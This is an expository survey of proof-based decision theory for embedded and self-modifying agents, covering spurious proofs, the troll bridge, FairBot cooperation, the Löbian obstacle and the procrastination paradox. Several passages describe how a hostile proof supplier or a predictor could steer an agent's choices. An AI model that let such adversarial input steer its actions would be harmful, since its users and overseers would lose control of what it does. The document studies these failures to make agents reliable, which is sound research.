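Searching for short proofs first does not reliably prevent spurious proofs, as Slepnev (2012) showed in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. It is ordinarily very easy to prove that taking the $10 gives 10, but if the world program runs a long computation before paying out the 10, the proof has to follow that computation and becomes much longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it does not depend on what happens when the agent takes the $10. An agent that prefers short proofs will then find the spurious one first. If the long computation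 ended in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would still lead the agent to choose the right bill, but for the wrong reason.

In Slepnev's main example, an agent receives a proof from a hostile component outside it. The agent checks the proof and takes action a if the proof shows that a gives utility u and that any other action gives at most u. Action 1 gives utility 5 and action 2 gives utility 10. The hostile component searches for a proof of "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5", and gives the agent the proof if it finds one. Such a proof would make the agent take action 1, which would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem the proof exists, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

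This agent has nearly the same structure as the suggester-verifier architecture, but it lacks that design's guarantee against a hostile suggester. The guarantee holds because the target theorem compares two values of EU that don't depend on which action the agent takes. When the verifier accepts sentences about what happens *if* the agent acts, the suggester can make such a sentence true by getting the agent not to act.

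### What a choice requires

The "if … then" of formal logic is the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Someone choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill wants to know what *would* happen if they took the $10. If they take the $5 instead, a statement about what would have happened is a counterfactual. The counterfactual "If I had taken the $10, I would have got nothing" is false, even though the corresponding material conditional is true because its first part is false.

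Most theories of counterfactuals deal with situations that could have been the case. But a program with fixed code and input can produce only one output, so supposing that it produces another means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a theory of good decisions for embedded agents needs such "counterpossibles". They examine two attempts to formalize them, one based on causal graphs and one based on proof search.

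From outside, a designer can easily find the value of taking the $10 by replacing the agent program with one that takes it and seeing that the new program gets 10. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could do likewise by proving what each possible program would get in its place. This gives correct values whenever the outcome depends on the agent only through its output. But it requires a world description with a marked gap where the agent goes, and Demski and Garrabrant observe that making this gap is most of the difficulty. An agent that has to recognise copies of itself by reasoning does not start with the gap, so researchers kept trying to make conditionals about the agent's own output work.

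### Taking any action that the agent proves it will not take

Vladimir Nesov suggested a simple repair. A spurious proof gives an action a false value by way of a proof that the agent won't take it, so the agent can be built to make such a proof impossible. Slepnev (2011) used this rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where the agent can ask an oracle what T proves:

1. If T proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a.
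2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u for which T proves A = a → U = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe". If T proved that the agent would not take some action a, the agent would take a, and T would have proved a falsehood. A sound T therefore never proves A ≠ a for any action a.

T therefore proves at most one utility for each action. In the five-and-ten problem, T proves A = 10 → U = 10 from the world program alone. If it also proved A = 10 → U = 0, it would prove A ≠ 10, which we have just ruled out. So the agent finds the values 5 and 10 and takes the $10.

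Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take only the second box. The agent can take the second box or both. The prediction is a call to the agent's program, so it is always right. T can prove from the world program that taking only the second box gives $1,000,000 and taking both gives $1,000, so the agent takes only the second box. In general, whenever T proves that some action is the best, this agent takes that action.

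The guarantee is relative to T and needs an oracle that no computer can provide. It also doesn't cover worlds where T cannot determine the utility of some action. In the comments on his post, Slepnev says that such worlds often arise in games between players with different programs or payoffs, and that he has no good solution for them.

An agent can also follow the rule without a separate first step. *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes an agent that checks each action in turn and takes the first one that T proves leads to the best outcome. If T proved that the agent would not take an action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and the agent would take an action based on such a proof. Benson-Tilsen proves that something like this is unavoidable for the agents with a known search order. If the designers know only the actions and the possible utilities,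 the only order that guarantees the best result is to try the highest possible utility first for every action.

Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with this solution. The agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also gives the agent an odd picture of the actions it rejects. Because T does not prove A ≠ 5, T has a model in which the agent takes the $5. T still proves the correct payoffs in that model, so the agent must have taken the $5 through step 1, after "proving" that it would not. (The "proof" is one of the extra numbers that such models contain.) This is harmless when the $5 bill pays 5 regardless of why the agent takes it, but it matters when the payoff depends on whether the agent's logic has gone wrong.

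### The troll bridge

An agent comes to a bridge with a troll under it. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the simplest version means that the agent's theory, PA, is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

| Action | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Do not cross | 0 | 0 |

The problem comes from Sam Eisenstat, and Demski (2019), in *Troll Bridge*, gives it with these payoffs. The simplest agent to consider is the one in Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which crosses if PA proves "if I cross, I get 10" and otherwise stays where it is. This agent follows Nesov's rule implicitly, since a proof that it does not cross would make it cross. PA can reason about it as follows:

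1. Suppose the agent crosses.
2. By its code, PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists and that such a proof makes the agent cross. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA therefore proves that the agent crosses and gets 10. It gets 10 for crossing only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which PA can prove about itself, PA is inconsistent.
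6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So PA proves that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. If PA also proved that crossing gives 10, the agent would cross, and by the same argument PA would be inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the agent stays and gets 0, whereas a program that always crosses gets 10.

The earlier example with EU also had an action whose value depended on the consistency of the agent's theory. That agent declined the action because it had no proof either way, whereas the agent at the bridge proves that the action leads to disaster.

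Eisenstat wanted to refute Scott Garrabrant's conjecture about counterfactuals. The conjecture was roughly that if PA proves "if φ, then ψ" but does not prove "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ is what would happen if φ were true. This would explain why spurious proofs are spurious, because PA proves contradictory consequences of any action that it can prove the agent won't take. At the bridge, however, PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion and does not prove that it leads to safety, so the conjecture implies that the bridge really would blow up if the agent crossed.

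A version based on proof length also fails. If the agent searches only for proofs of up to n characters, the length of the proof that crossing is bad grows only like log n. PA also proves that crossing gives 10, since running the agent shows that it stays, but this proof must be longer than n characters, or the agent would have found it and crossed. The misleading conditional, that crossing is bad, therefore has the shorter proof.

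### Whether refusing to cross is an error

Demski objects that the proof-based agent is certain the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it ought to be uncertain. The agent reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. He does not object to its staying off the bridge, since it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that PA is consistent, and so has no grounds for assuming the bridge is safe.

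To show that this is more than an odd line of thought, he gives the agent probabilities. The agent is certain of whatever PA proves, and it crosses if crossing has probability 0, which is Nesov's rule in another form. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the probability-0 rule. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10 and the agent crosses anyway. Since crossing has an expected utility of −10 and staying has 0, the agent must have crossed because of the rule, so the bridge blows up. PA therefore proves "if it is provable that crossing gives −10, then crossing gives −10", and by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing gives −10.

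The agent now refuses to cross, however unlikely it first thought an explosion was. It would also refuse if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing raised it by 10. An agent that can weigh risks should accept that gamble, and Demski considers refusing it an outright mistake. He claims the argument extends to agents that don't know every consequence of their beliefs, as long as they eventually find the proof and accept it. Such an agent might cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again.

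Eisenstat locates the fault in the step from "the agent crosses" to "its search found a proof". The search causes the action, so this step reasons from effect to cause. When we ask what would happen if a barometer read "storm", we don't conclude that there would be a storm. Causal models avoid such conclusions by cutting the link between an action and its causes before working out the effects. Nobody has an equally good method for doing this within mathematics.

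One commenter on Demski's post defends the agent, restating its reasoning as the argument that if it crosses, it must have proved that it is consistent, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. The commenter says this seems sane, and that anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross would be right to expect an explosion. Another commenter replies that these expectations are correct for an observer but not for the agent, which should consider only what its action causes.

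Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players sacrifice their queens and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and concludes that the sacrifice is a mistake. In reply to the first commenter, Demski conceded that if a move looks bad for independent reasons, it can be reasonable to expect more bad moves after it. But he maintained that it is circular to think a move bad only because bad moves would follow, when the only reason to expect them is that the first move is bad. He allowed that the proof-based agent might be closer to the reasonable case, since it has an independent reason to stay.

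That excuse does not apply to the probabilistic agent, so its case is the stronger evidence that something is wrong. The troll's threat depends on a failure that never happens, and the agent loses 10 by taking the threat into account. This is a reply to those supporters of proof-based decision theory who still call the problem unfair because it penalizes an agent for a feature of its reasoning.

### Replacing the conditional

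Casper's *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents the two problems as a dilemma. An agent that goes along with a proof that it will take some action is vulnerable to spurious proofs, and an adversary who supplies them can choose its actions, while an agent willing to defy such a proof is vulnerable to the troll. Demski reaches a similar conclusion but thinks that spurious proofs are far more common than trolls, and that dropping Nesov's rule would therefore make matters worse.

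Casper describes one way out, which is to stop deriving counterfactuals from conditionals. The agent then keeps a separate estimate of what crossing would lead to, and this estimate may disagree with a conditional that it has proved. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to an explosion, but its separate estimate is still favourable. It crosses because it expects to gain, so the troll does not blow up the bridge. "If it is provable that crossing is bad, then crossing is bad" therefore no longer follows, and Löb's theorem cannot be applied. This solves the problem but leaves open where the separate estimates come from.

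Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, has the same gap. An agent following it supposes that the mathematical function behind its decision had a different output. Schwarz objects that they never explain how to calculate the probability of an outcome under this supposition, and he doubts that the agent needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary proposition that might be true. This suits a person who is unsure of their own character, but it is less useful to a program that can read its own code and calculate which kind of agent it is.

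Knowing one's own choice does not always cause the trouble. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that cases where people know in advance what their choice will lead to pose no distinctive new problem for causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its actions cause, though many have thought they do. Some of these cases, he argues, are instead problems for theories of what we do when we suppose that something were so. That fits the five-and-ten problem, in which a person who already knows they will take the $10 can still see that the $5 would give them $5.

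Demski and Garrabrant also warn that a reliable predictor who tells an agent what it will do can steer the agent by choosing among the predictions that would come true if announced. The predictor cannot steer an agent that always does the opposite of what it hears, because no announced prediction would be accurate. Nesov's rule applies the same policy to the agent's own proofs.

Learning from experience might supply the missing values. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) considers agents that face decisions repeatedly and don't know all the logical consequences of what they know. A rational agent in this sense tests, infinitely often, every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to get high rewards, and follows the ones that deliver the rewards they predict. An agent that sometimes takes the $10 will notice that it gets a reward of 10 when it does.

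This depends on trying actions that seem bad, and Demski and Garrabrant give a case where such trials mislead the agent. An applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. If the applicant steals only in a rare random trial, the theft may go unpunished because the interviewer could not predict it or dismisses it as a one-off. The applicant would then learn that stealing is profitable, although an applicant who stole as a matter of policy would never get the job. Repeated trials are also of little use for a decision that an agent can make only once, such as irreversibly replacing its own program.

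### Programs that cooperate by proof

The reasoning that costs the agent $5 also lets two copies of FairBot cooperate. Barasz and colleagues developed this use of Löb's theorem at a 2013 workshop and published it as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

Game theorists already had a simpler way for programs to cooperate. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Critch's example is IsMeBot, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Two copies get 2 each, and a player who switches to another program gets at most 1 because IsMeBot defects against it. But if one player adds even a harmless comment to the code, the texts no longer match and IsMeBot defects.

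FairBot responds to what its opponent does rather than to how the opponent's code is written. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) considers a FairBot with no limit on proof length, which cooperates if and only if T proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Two copies of this FairBot cooperate by the same argument as before, using Löb's theorem instead of Critch's bounded version.

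Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium if T is sound. If one player switches to a program that defects against FairBot, T has no proof that this program cooperates, so FairBot defects and the player gets 1 instead of 2. A player who switches to a program that cooperates with FairBot gets at most 2, which is no improvement.

In both the five-and-ten problem and a match between two FairBots, a sentence becomes true because a proof of it would lead a program to make it true. FairBot acts on a proof about what its opponent does, and the opponent does it. The agent choosing between the two bills instead acts on a conditional about an action it does not take, and that conditional is true whatever the bill is worth.

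FairBot does not compare the payoffs of its own actions. Against a program that always cooperates, it cooperates and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Its programmer chose mutual cooperation in advance as the outcome to try to prove. If the programmer picks defection instead, as in CUPOD, the result is defection. Slepnev's agent does compare payoffs, and it cooperates with an exact copy of itself without needing Löb's theorem. Both copies must give the same output, so T proves that cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1. If the opponent is written differently, T may have no such proof, and the agent then has no way to choose.

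## Approving a successor that reasons in the same way

When two copies of FairBot meet, each only has to prove that the other will cooperate. An agent that wants to build a copy of itself, or just keep running its present code, has to prove that whatever the copy does will be at least as good as the default. The copy will act on proofs that nobody has found yet, and because of Löb's theorem, the agent usually can't infer that a sentence is true from the fact that a proof of it exists. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It is hard to remove safely because an agent that trusts its successors too freely can put off its task forever.

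### What the agent has to prove

Fallenstein and Soares write out the proof that such an agent would like to give. The agent has made an observation o and is considering an action a that leaves it with a policy π′ for the next step. The next step brings some new quantities:

- P′(o′) is the probability that the agent's next observation will be o′.
- EU′(o′, a′) is the expected utility of then taking action a′.
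- P′(∗) is the probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that "observe, then act" no longer describes what happens. EU′∗ is the expected utility in that case.

The agent's theory T must prove that the value of a is the average over these outcomes:

(1) EU(ō, ā) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

The sum runs over all possible observations o′. Suppose that the new policy π′ is again a suggester-verifier agent, with its own theory T′, suggester σ′ and fallback policy π′_fb. T must also prove that following the new fallback at the next step would be no worse than taking the old fallback action now:

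(2) P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)) ≥ EU(ō, π_fb(ō))

The successor may never use its fallback, so (2) is about what would happen if it did. The agent still needs a guarantee that the successor will do at least as well as its own fallback, whatever it observes:

(3) ∀o′ ∈ O: EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′))

Probabilities are never negative, so (3) makes the right side of (1) at least as large as the left side of (2). Therefore EU(ō, ā) ≥ EU(ō, π_fb(ō)), which is the target theorem for a.

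Suppose, for example, that the boundary breaks down with probability 0.1, an outcome worth 0.2, and that the next observation is otherwise 1 (probability 0.5) or 2 (probability 0.4). If the new fallback's actions are worth 0.6 and 0.5 in these two cases, following it is worth 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.52. An old fallback worth 0.5 then satisfies (2). The successor might find an action worth 0.9 after observation 2, which would raise the total to 0.68. The parent doesn't have to know about that action, only that the successor will never choose anything worse than its fallback.

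### Reading the successor's code

The designers had an argument for (3) when they built the first agent: it either takes its fallback action or has a proof that its action is at least as good, and what T proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares have the agent repeat this argument about its successor, inside T. The agent then needs the soundness schema for the successor's theory, which they write with a variable n:

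(4) ∀n ∈ ℕ: □_T′⌜φ(n̄)⌝ → φ(n), for every formula φ(n)

Observations and actions are finite in number and can stand for natural numbers, so (4) also covers formulas about them. Let φ(o′, a′) be the inequality EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)), which the successor has to prove before it takes a′. Then T proves

(5) ∀o′ ∈ O, a′ ∈ A: □_T′⌜φ(ō′, ā′)⌝ → φ(o′, a′)

The rest comes from the successor's program. Its verifier lets through a new action only with a valid proof, and T can establish this by inspecting the code. With a′ standing for π′(o′), the action that the successor takes after o′, T proves

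(6) ∀o′ ∈ O: □_T′⌜φ(ō′, ā′)⌝ ∨ a′ = π′_fb(o′)

The parent does not know which action a′ is, so the quotation has to contain the numeral of a variable's value, as quasi-quotation allows. If the successor takes its fallback action, the two sides of the inequality are the same number. If it takes another action, T′ proves the inequality, and by (5) the inequality is true. Either way,

(7) ∀o′ ∈ O: EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′))

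This is the guarantee (3), and the agent can approve the rewrite.

### One theory for both agents

An agent that reasons in ZFC can prove that the theorems of PA are true, so it could approve a successor that reasons in PA, if PA can express the utilities. The successor would then be weaker than its parent, and its own successors weaker still, though some sequences of theories avoid this loss. We would naturally like a rewritten agent to keep its theory, so that T′ is T.

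Schema (4) then becomes T's own soundness schema, which makes T inconsistent. For example, the instance with 0 = 1 as φ is the statement that T is consistent.

The agent might try to get by with less. It doesn't have to trust every theorem of its successor, only the target theorems, so T could have (5) for this one inequality φ and nothing more. Löb's theorem blocks this as well. Reasoning in T:

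1. Suppose T proves that φ(o′, a′) holds for all observations and actions.
2. Then T proves φ(ō′, ā′) for each observation and action, by inserting the numerals.
3. By (5), φ(o′, a′) holds for all observations and actions.

So T proves "if T proves that φ always holds, then φ always holds", and by Löb's theorem T proves that φ always holds. That is, T proves that after every observation, every action is at least as good as the new fallback. Fallenstein and Soares remark that the new fallback would then be the worst of all possible policies. A verifier that used T would accept any action the suggester proposed. If T also proves that some action is worse than the fallback, T is inconsistent. Otherwise T might be consistent, but it has still proved something false unless every action really is at least as good as the fallback.

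If both agents use ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent, (4) is not available and the proof stops at (6). The agent knows that its successor will act only on valid proofs in ZFC, but it cannot conclude that the successor will act well. The same problem arises if the agent leaves its code unchanged, because its later self is also a successor that reasons in ZFC. *Vingean Reflection* explains an extreme form of this problem, in which most logical agents with a strict safety requirement want to destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will be safe in the future. *Open Problems*, a forum post from a workshop on this subject, calls this the "AI suicide problem".

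Löb's theorem blocks the general argument that a successor is reliable because it acts only on proofs, but it does not rule out every proof of (3). If the successor is a table with an action for each of ten observations, a proof in ZFC may be able to compare the utilities row by row without assuming that anyone's proofs are reliable. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore overstates the obstacle in saying that it forbids full certification of a successor. The paper settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

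### The same obstacle with a goal instead of utilities

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found the obstacle in a model without utilities and published it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). According to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work at a workshop in November 2012 with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and at another in April 2013.

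Their agent A₁ has a goal G and may build a successor, A₀, with the same goal and the same theory T. Let Built mean that A₁ builds A₀, and let Does(b) mean that A₀ takes action b. A₀ takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves G, so A₁ can prove from its code that

Built → ∀b (Does(b) → □_T⌜Does(b̄) → G⌝).

To justify building A₀, A₁ needs the same statement without the provability predicate:

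Built → ∀b (Does(b) → G).

The fuller version also allows for a successor that does nothing. It counts an action as acceptable if the action either achieves G or changes nothing important.

To get from the first statement to the second in this way, A₁ has to move from "T proves that b achieves G" to "b achieves G". By Löb's theorem, T proves that implication for a particular b only if T already proves that b achieves G. Suppose A₀ will drive a van and choose its own routes. A₁ could trust A₀'s future proof about a route only if T already proved that the route would get the van to its destination, and A₁ would need this for every route A₀ might take. This argument uses no complicated utilities or probabilities, so the difficulty does not come from the details of Fallenstein and Soares's model.

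### Successors that the parent cannot predict

A parent that checked every route in advance would be doing all of its successor's thinking. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the rule against this the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if a parent could work out what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no smarter than the parent. A parent therefore has to reason about its successor more abstractly.

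Standard planning methods don't do this. Backward induction, for example, finds the best action for every situation that could arise at the last step, then uses these results to find the best actions for the step before, and so on back to the present. An agent that plans this way settles all its later choices before making the first one, which leaves nothing for a more intelligent version of itself to work out.

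Human designers can reason abstractly about programs that outperform them. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers were not champion players, so they could not foresee its moves. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win. According to Soares and Fallenstein, existing verification methods could show that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war would have far more freedom to devise strategies nobody had thought of.

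According to Arbital, the principle means that in a formal proof, the parent may mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. The guarantee (3) satisfies this rule because it covers all observations o′ and refers to the action only as π′(o′). Checking a table of ten actions row by row breaks the rule. The Löbian obstacle matters because the proofs it does not block tend to be of this second kind, which relies on predicting the successor's actions.

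### Four kinds of trust

A solution should let an agent do more than approve its successors. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes four things a reasonable agent ought to be able to do, most of them adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each case, a machine M reasons in a theory T and may perform some action once it has established a sentence A.

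- Naturalistic trust: M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in T, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M should be able to act on the report without checking the proof line by line.
- Reflective trust: M proves that a proof of A exists, but the proof is too long for M to write out. M should be able to act anyway.
- Reflectively coherent trust: the required sentence has the form ∀n A(n), and M has proved that each case A(n̄) is provable. M should be able to act as if it had proved the general claim.
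- Disjunctive trust: M has proved "A is true or A is provable". M should be able to act, since it would be entitled to act in either case.

Without the soundness schema, M is stuck in all four. Weaver points out that we can handle the first two simply by letting M perform an action when it has proved either A or □A. This changes only what M does. T gains no new theorems, so it stays consistent.

The same change helps with what *Vingean Reflection* calls the notebook problem. An agent running out of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it down in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and concludes that it proved the theorem, but it cannot conclude that the theorem is true. Under Weaver's rule it can still act on the entry.

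Imitation is harder. Suppose an agent sees a copy of itself, in a situation just like its own, choose an action after a long calculation. The agent could save time by doing the same, but if the copy also follows Weaver's rule, the agent can't tell whether the copy acted on a proof of A, of □A, of □□A or of a statement with more boxes. One commenter doubts that the agent should imitate at all, because a predictor could get it to take any action a by telling it "you are about to take action a". The agent would conclude that a must be safe and take it. In response, the post was changed to require that the copy reached its decision by its own calculation, so that some version of the agent has done the work.

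Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a theory could prove ∀n A(n) whenever it proves ∀n □A(n̄), which would give it reflectively coherent trust. Weaver showed that no consistent theory T can do this if T contains PA and a program can list its axioms. He let A(n) be the statement that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Like PA, T proves that every case is provable, so the step to ∀n A(n) would make it prove its own consistency. An agent could still adopt a rule of acting as if ∀n A(n) were proved. Accepting □∀n A(n) in place of ∀n A(n) is not enough, because M may be unable to prove that either.

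Weaver's simple change also fails for disjunctive trust, in a form that Cameron Freer suggested, because M has proved neither A nor □A individually. Having M ignore provability predicates when it decides what it may do would also fail, because PA proves the sentence "if PA proves that it is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves" from both halves leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. Weaver concludes that M needs a more principled rule, and proposes one based on which sentences M is entitled to assert.

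### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent's only goal is to press a certain button, and it doesn't matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. Fallenstein and Soares imagine it reasoning as follows:

1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, either I will press it, or I will have found a good argument that I will press it later still.
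3. Either way, I will press the button eventually.
4. So there is no harm in not pressing it now.

The agent therefore does nothing. The next step is the same, so the agent does nothing then either and never presses the button. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2013 and named it the procrastination paradox.

The argument fits into the suggester-verifier model if T includes its own soundness schema. There is one observation, ô, and there are two actions, 1 for pressing the button and 0 for waiting. The fallback is to press. Let s be the action that the agent's own program takes after ô. Pressing has a utility of 1, and waiting is worth whatever the same program achieves at the next step:

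EU(ô, 1) = 1 and EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, s).

This definition of utility mentions a program that itself uses the definition, which the methods behind the diagonal lemma allow. T can now reason about the program:

1. By the program's code, either s is the fallback action 1, or T proves EU(ô, s̄) ≥ EU(ô, 1).
2. If s is 1, then EU(ô, s) = 1.
3. If T proves the inequality, then by the soundness schema it is true, so EU(ô, s) ≥ 1.
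4. In both cases EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, s) ≥ 1 = EU(ô, 1).

The last line is the target theorem for waiting. A suggester that proposes to wait can supply this proof at every step, and the verifier will accept it.

The paradox can arise even without a theory that has its own soundness schema, which would be inconsistent and prove everything. The informal argument uses only the agent's trust in its successor's reasoning. Versions of it also affect a logic that uses probabilities and some consistent sequences of theories in which each theory trusts the next. In the consistent cases, the agents' theories can imply that someone will eventually press the button, although nobody ever does. These theories are unsound, like the theory of the earlier agent that waits forever for a payment because it believes that the program M will stop. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* concludes that the strongest ways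 of adding trust lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

### Why an agent that uses ZFC presses the button

ZFC lacks the soundness schema, so an agent that uses ZFC cannot take the third step of the proof above. Without a proof that waiting is good enough, the agent takes its fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The missing inference would let the agent approve a useful rewrite, but also let it approve waiting forever.

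That one proof fails does not mean that no other proof exists. A more concrete version of the example settles this. Let waiting be worth 1 if the agent's program presses the button after ô, and 0 if it does not. Every later step is the same, so this is what waiting would really achieve. Let p be the sentence "the program presses the button". The target theorem for waiting is then equivalent to p. Suppose also that the suggester is ideal and finds a proof of this theorem whenever there is one. The program waits exactly if ZFC proves p, and otherwise presses, so ZFC can prove from the code that

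p ↔ ¬□p.

This is Gödel's sentence, which amounts to "I am not provable". If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove p, so the agent presses the button and p is true. The agent presses only because it can't prove that it will. If its theory did prove p, the agent would wait and p would be false.

The result does not depend much on the choice of fallback. If the fallback is to wait, ZFC can still prove that pressing is at least as good, because no utility is greater than 1. The agent then presses if its suggester proposes it. But the agent's caution does not help it tell good successors from bad ones. It rightly rejects the plan to wait, but in the same way it rejects a successor that would press the button and go on to do much else.

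### Does the paradox depend on endless time?

The argument for waiting resembles a proof by induction with no base case. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* observes that each agent passes the task to the next, but nothing guarantees that any of them will do it. This can happen only if the chain of successors never ends. If there are 1,000 steps, the last agent has nobody to rely on and presses the button, so all the earlier agents can wait and correctly expect it to be pressed.

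Another commenter finds the paradox hard to take seriously because many methods of reasoning break down when time is unlimited, and real agents are unlikely to face such situations. The reply in the discussion is that even with unlimited time, people see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it immediately. A formal theory that misses this leaves out something about how people reason, and we would want to know what that is before relying on the theory.

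The paradox also disappears if delay reduces the payoff. Suppose that pressing the button after t steps is worth 0.9ᵗ. Waiting once then reduces the best possible result from 1 to 0.9, so a sound theory cannot prove that waiting is as good as pressing. A constant risk that something will destroy the agent before the next step has the same effect. Real agents always face some such risk, so the original example is unrealistic in leaving it out. But a discounted utility function has to treat everything after some distant time as nearly worthless, and it isn't obvious that designers should want this. One participant asks whether a flourishing civilisation that died out after some finite time, however long, could be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely.

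### Gödel machines

If a Gödel machine does not rewrite itself, it continues as it is. Its own future reasoning therefore appears on both sides of its target theorem, and causes a problem on each side.

If the proposed program is another Gödel machine with the same theory, the current machine has to show that the new one will choose well, so it meets the Löbian obstacle in the form described above. It could accept only programs with weaker theories, but each rewrite would then reduce what the machine can prove.

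Suppose that a simple new program is worth 0.8, and that carrying on with the current one is worth 0.6 if the machine's theory is consistent. To prove that switching is better, the machine has to rule out that carrying on is worth more than 0.8. But it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory would let its verifier accept any action, including, by luck, the best one. The machine may therefore be unable to approve even a program that does no reasoning of its own, because its present self might be faulty in a way that happens to turn out well.

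Fallenstein and Soares's conclusion that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than its fallback seems too general. If delay would lose so much utility that even perfect behaviour later could not make up for it, the machine can prove, without trusting its own theory, that switching now is better. And in Schmidhuber's version with ≥ instead of >, the machine can approve a change that provably leaves all its outputs the same, such as a subroutine that uses less memory, provided its utility depends only on those outputs. The difficulty remains for the rewrites the machine is designed to find, which would make it choose better actions.

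### Objections

One critic with experience in program verification argues that an agent does not need a general argument for trusting its successors, because it can choose changes that are easy to check. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, work out which groups might follow which, and check all the paths mechanically. Or it could require a separate proof of safety for each change. Defenders of the research reply that their model already requires such a proof, and that the obstacle is how the agent can find one. Designers can study the first version of a system in detail, but not its millionth, which a far more capable predecessor may build on principles unknown to them. They therefore have to argue that every version builds only safe successors, and the first version has to argue in the same way about its own successors.

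The critic also asks why human reasoning never seems to run into the obstacle, and wants to see a concrete system that does. In reply, the defenders can point only to simple formal models and to their doubt that human judgement could reliably preserve someone's values through billions of changes to their own mind. These points are a reason to study the problem, but they do not show that a practical system will face it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning currently available.

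Hibbard makes a different objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A proof-based agent has to assume prior probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory. He argues that these priors are arbitrary, so the agent's proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The objection is fair for conditions (1) and (2), which describe the environment. But the guarantee (3) also depends on what the successor's program does, and proof is well suited to establishing that.

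The obstacle is different from a limit on what programs can decide, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves such a limit for a gate that must always finish and either accept or reject each proposed update to a program. No such gate can accept all improvements and nothing else. The proof counts a program as good if it outputs 1 and as bad otherwise, and assumes the present program is bad. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an update that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The result still holds if the gate can use randomness and make occasional errors.

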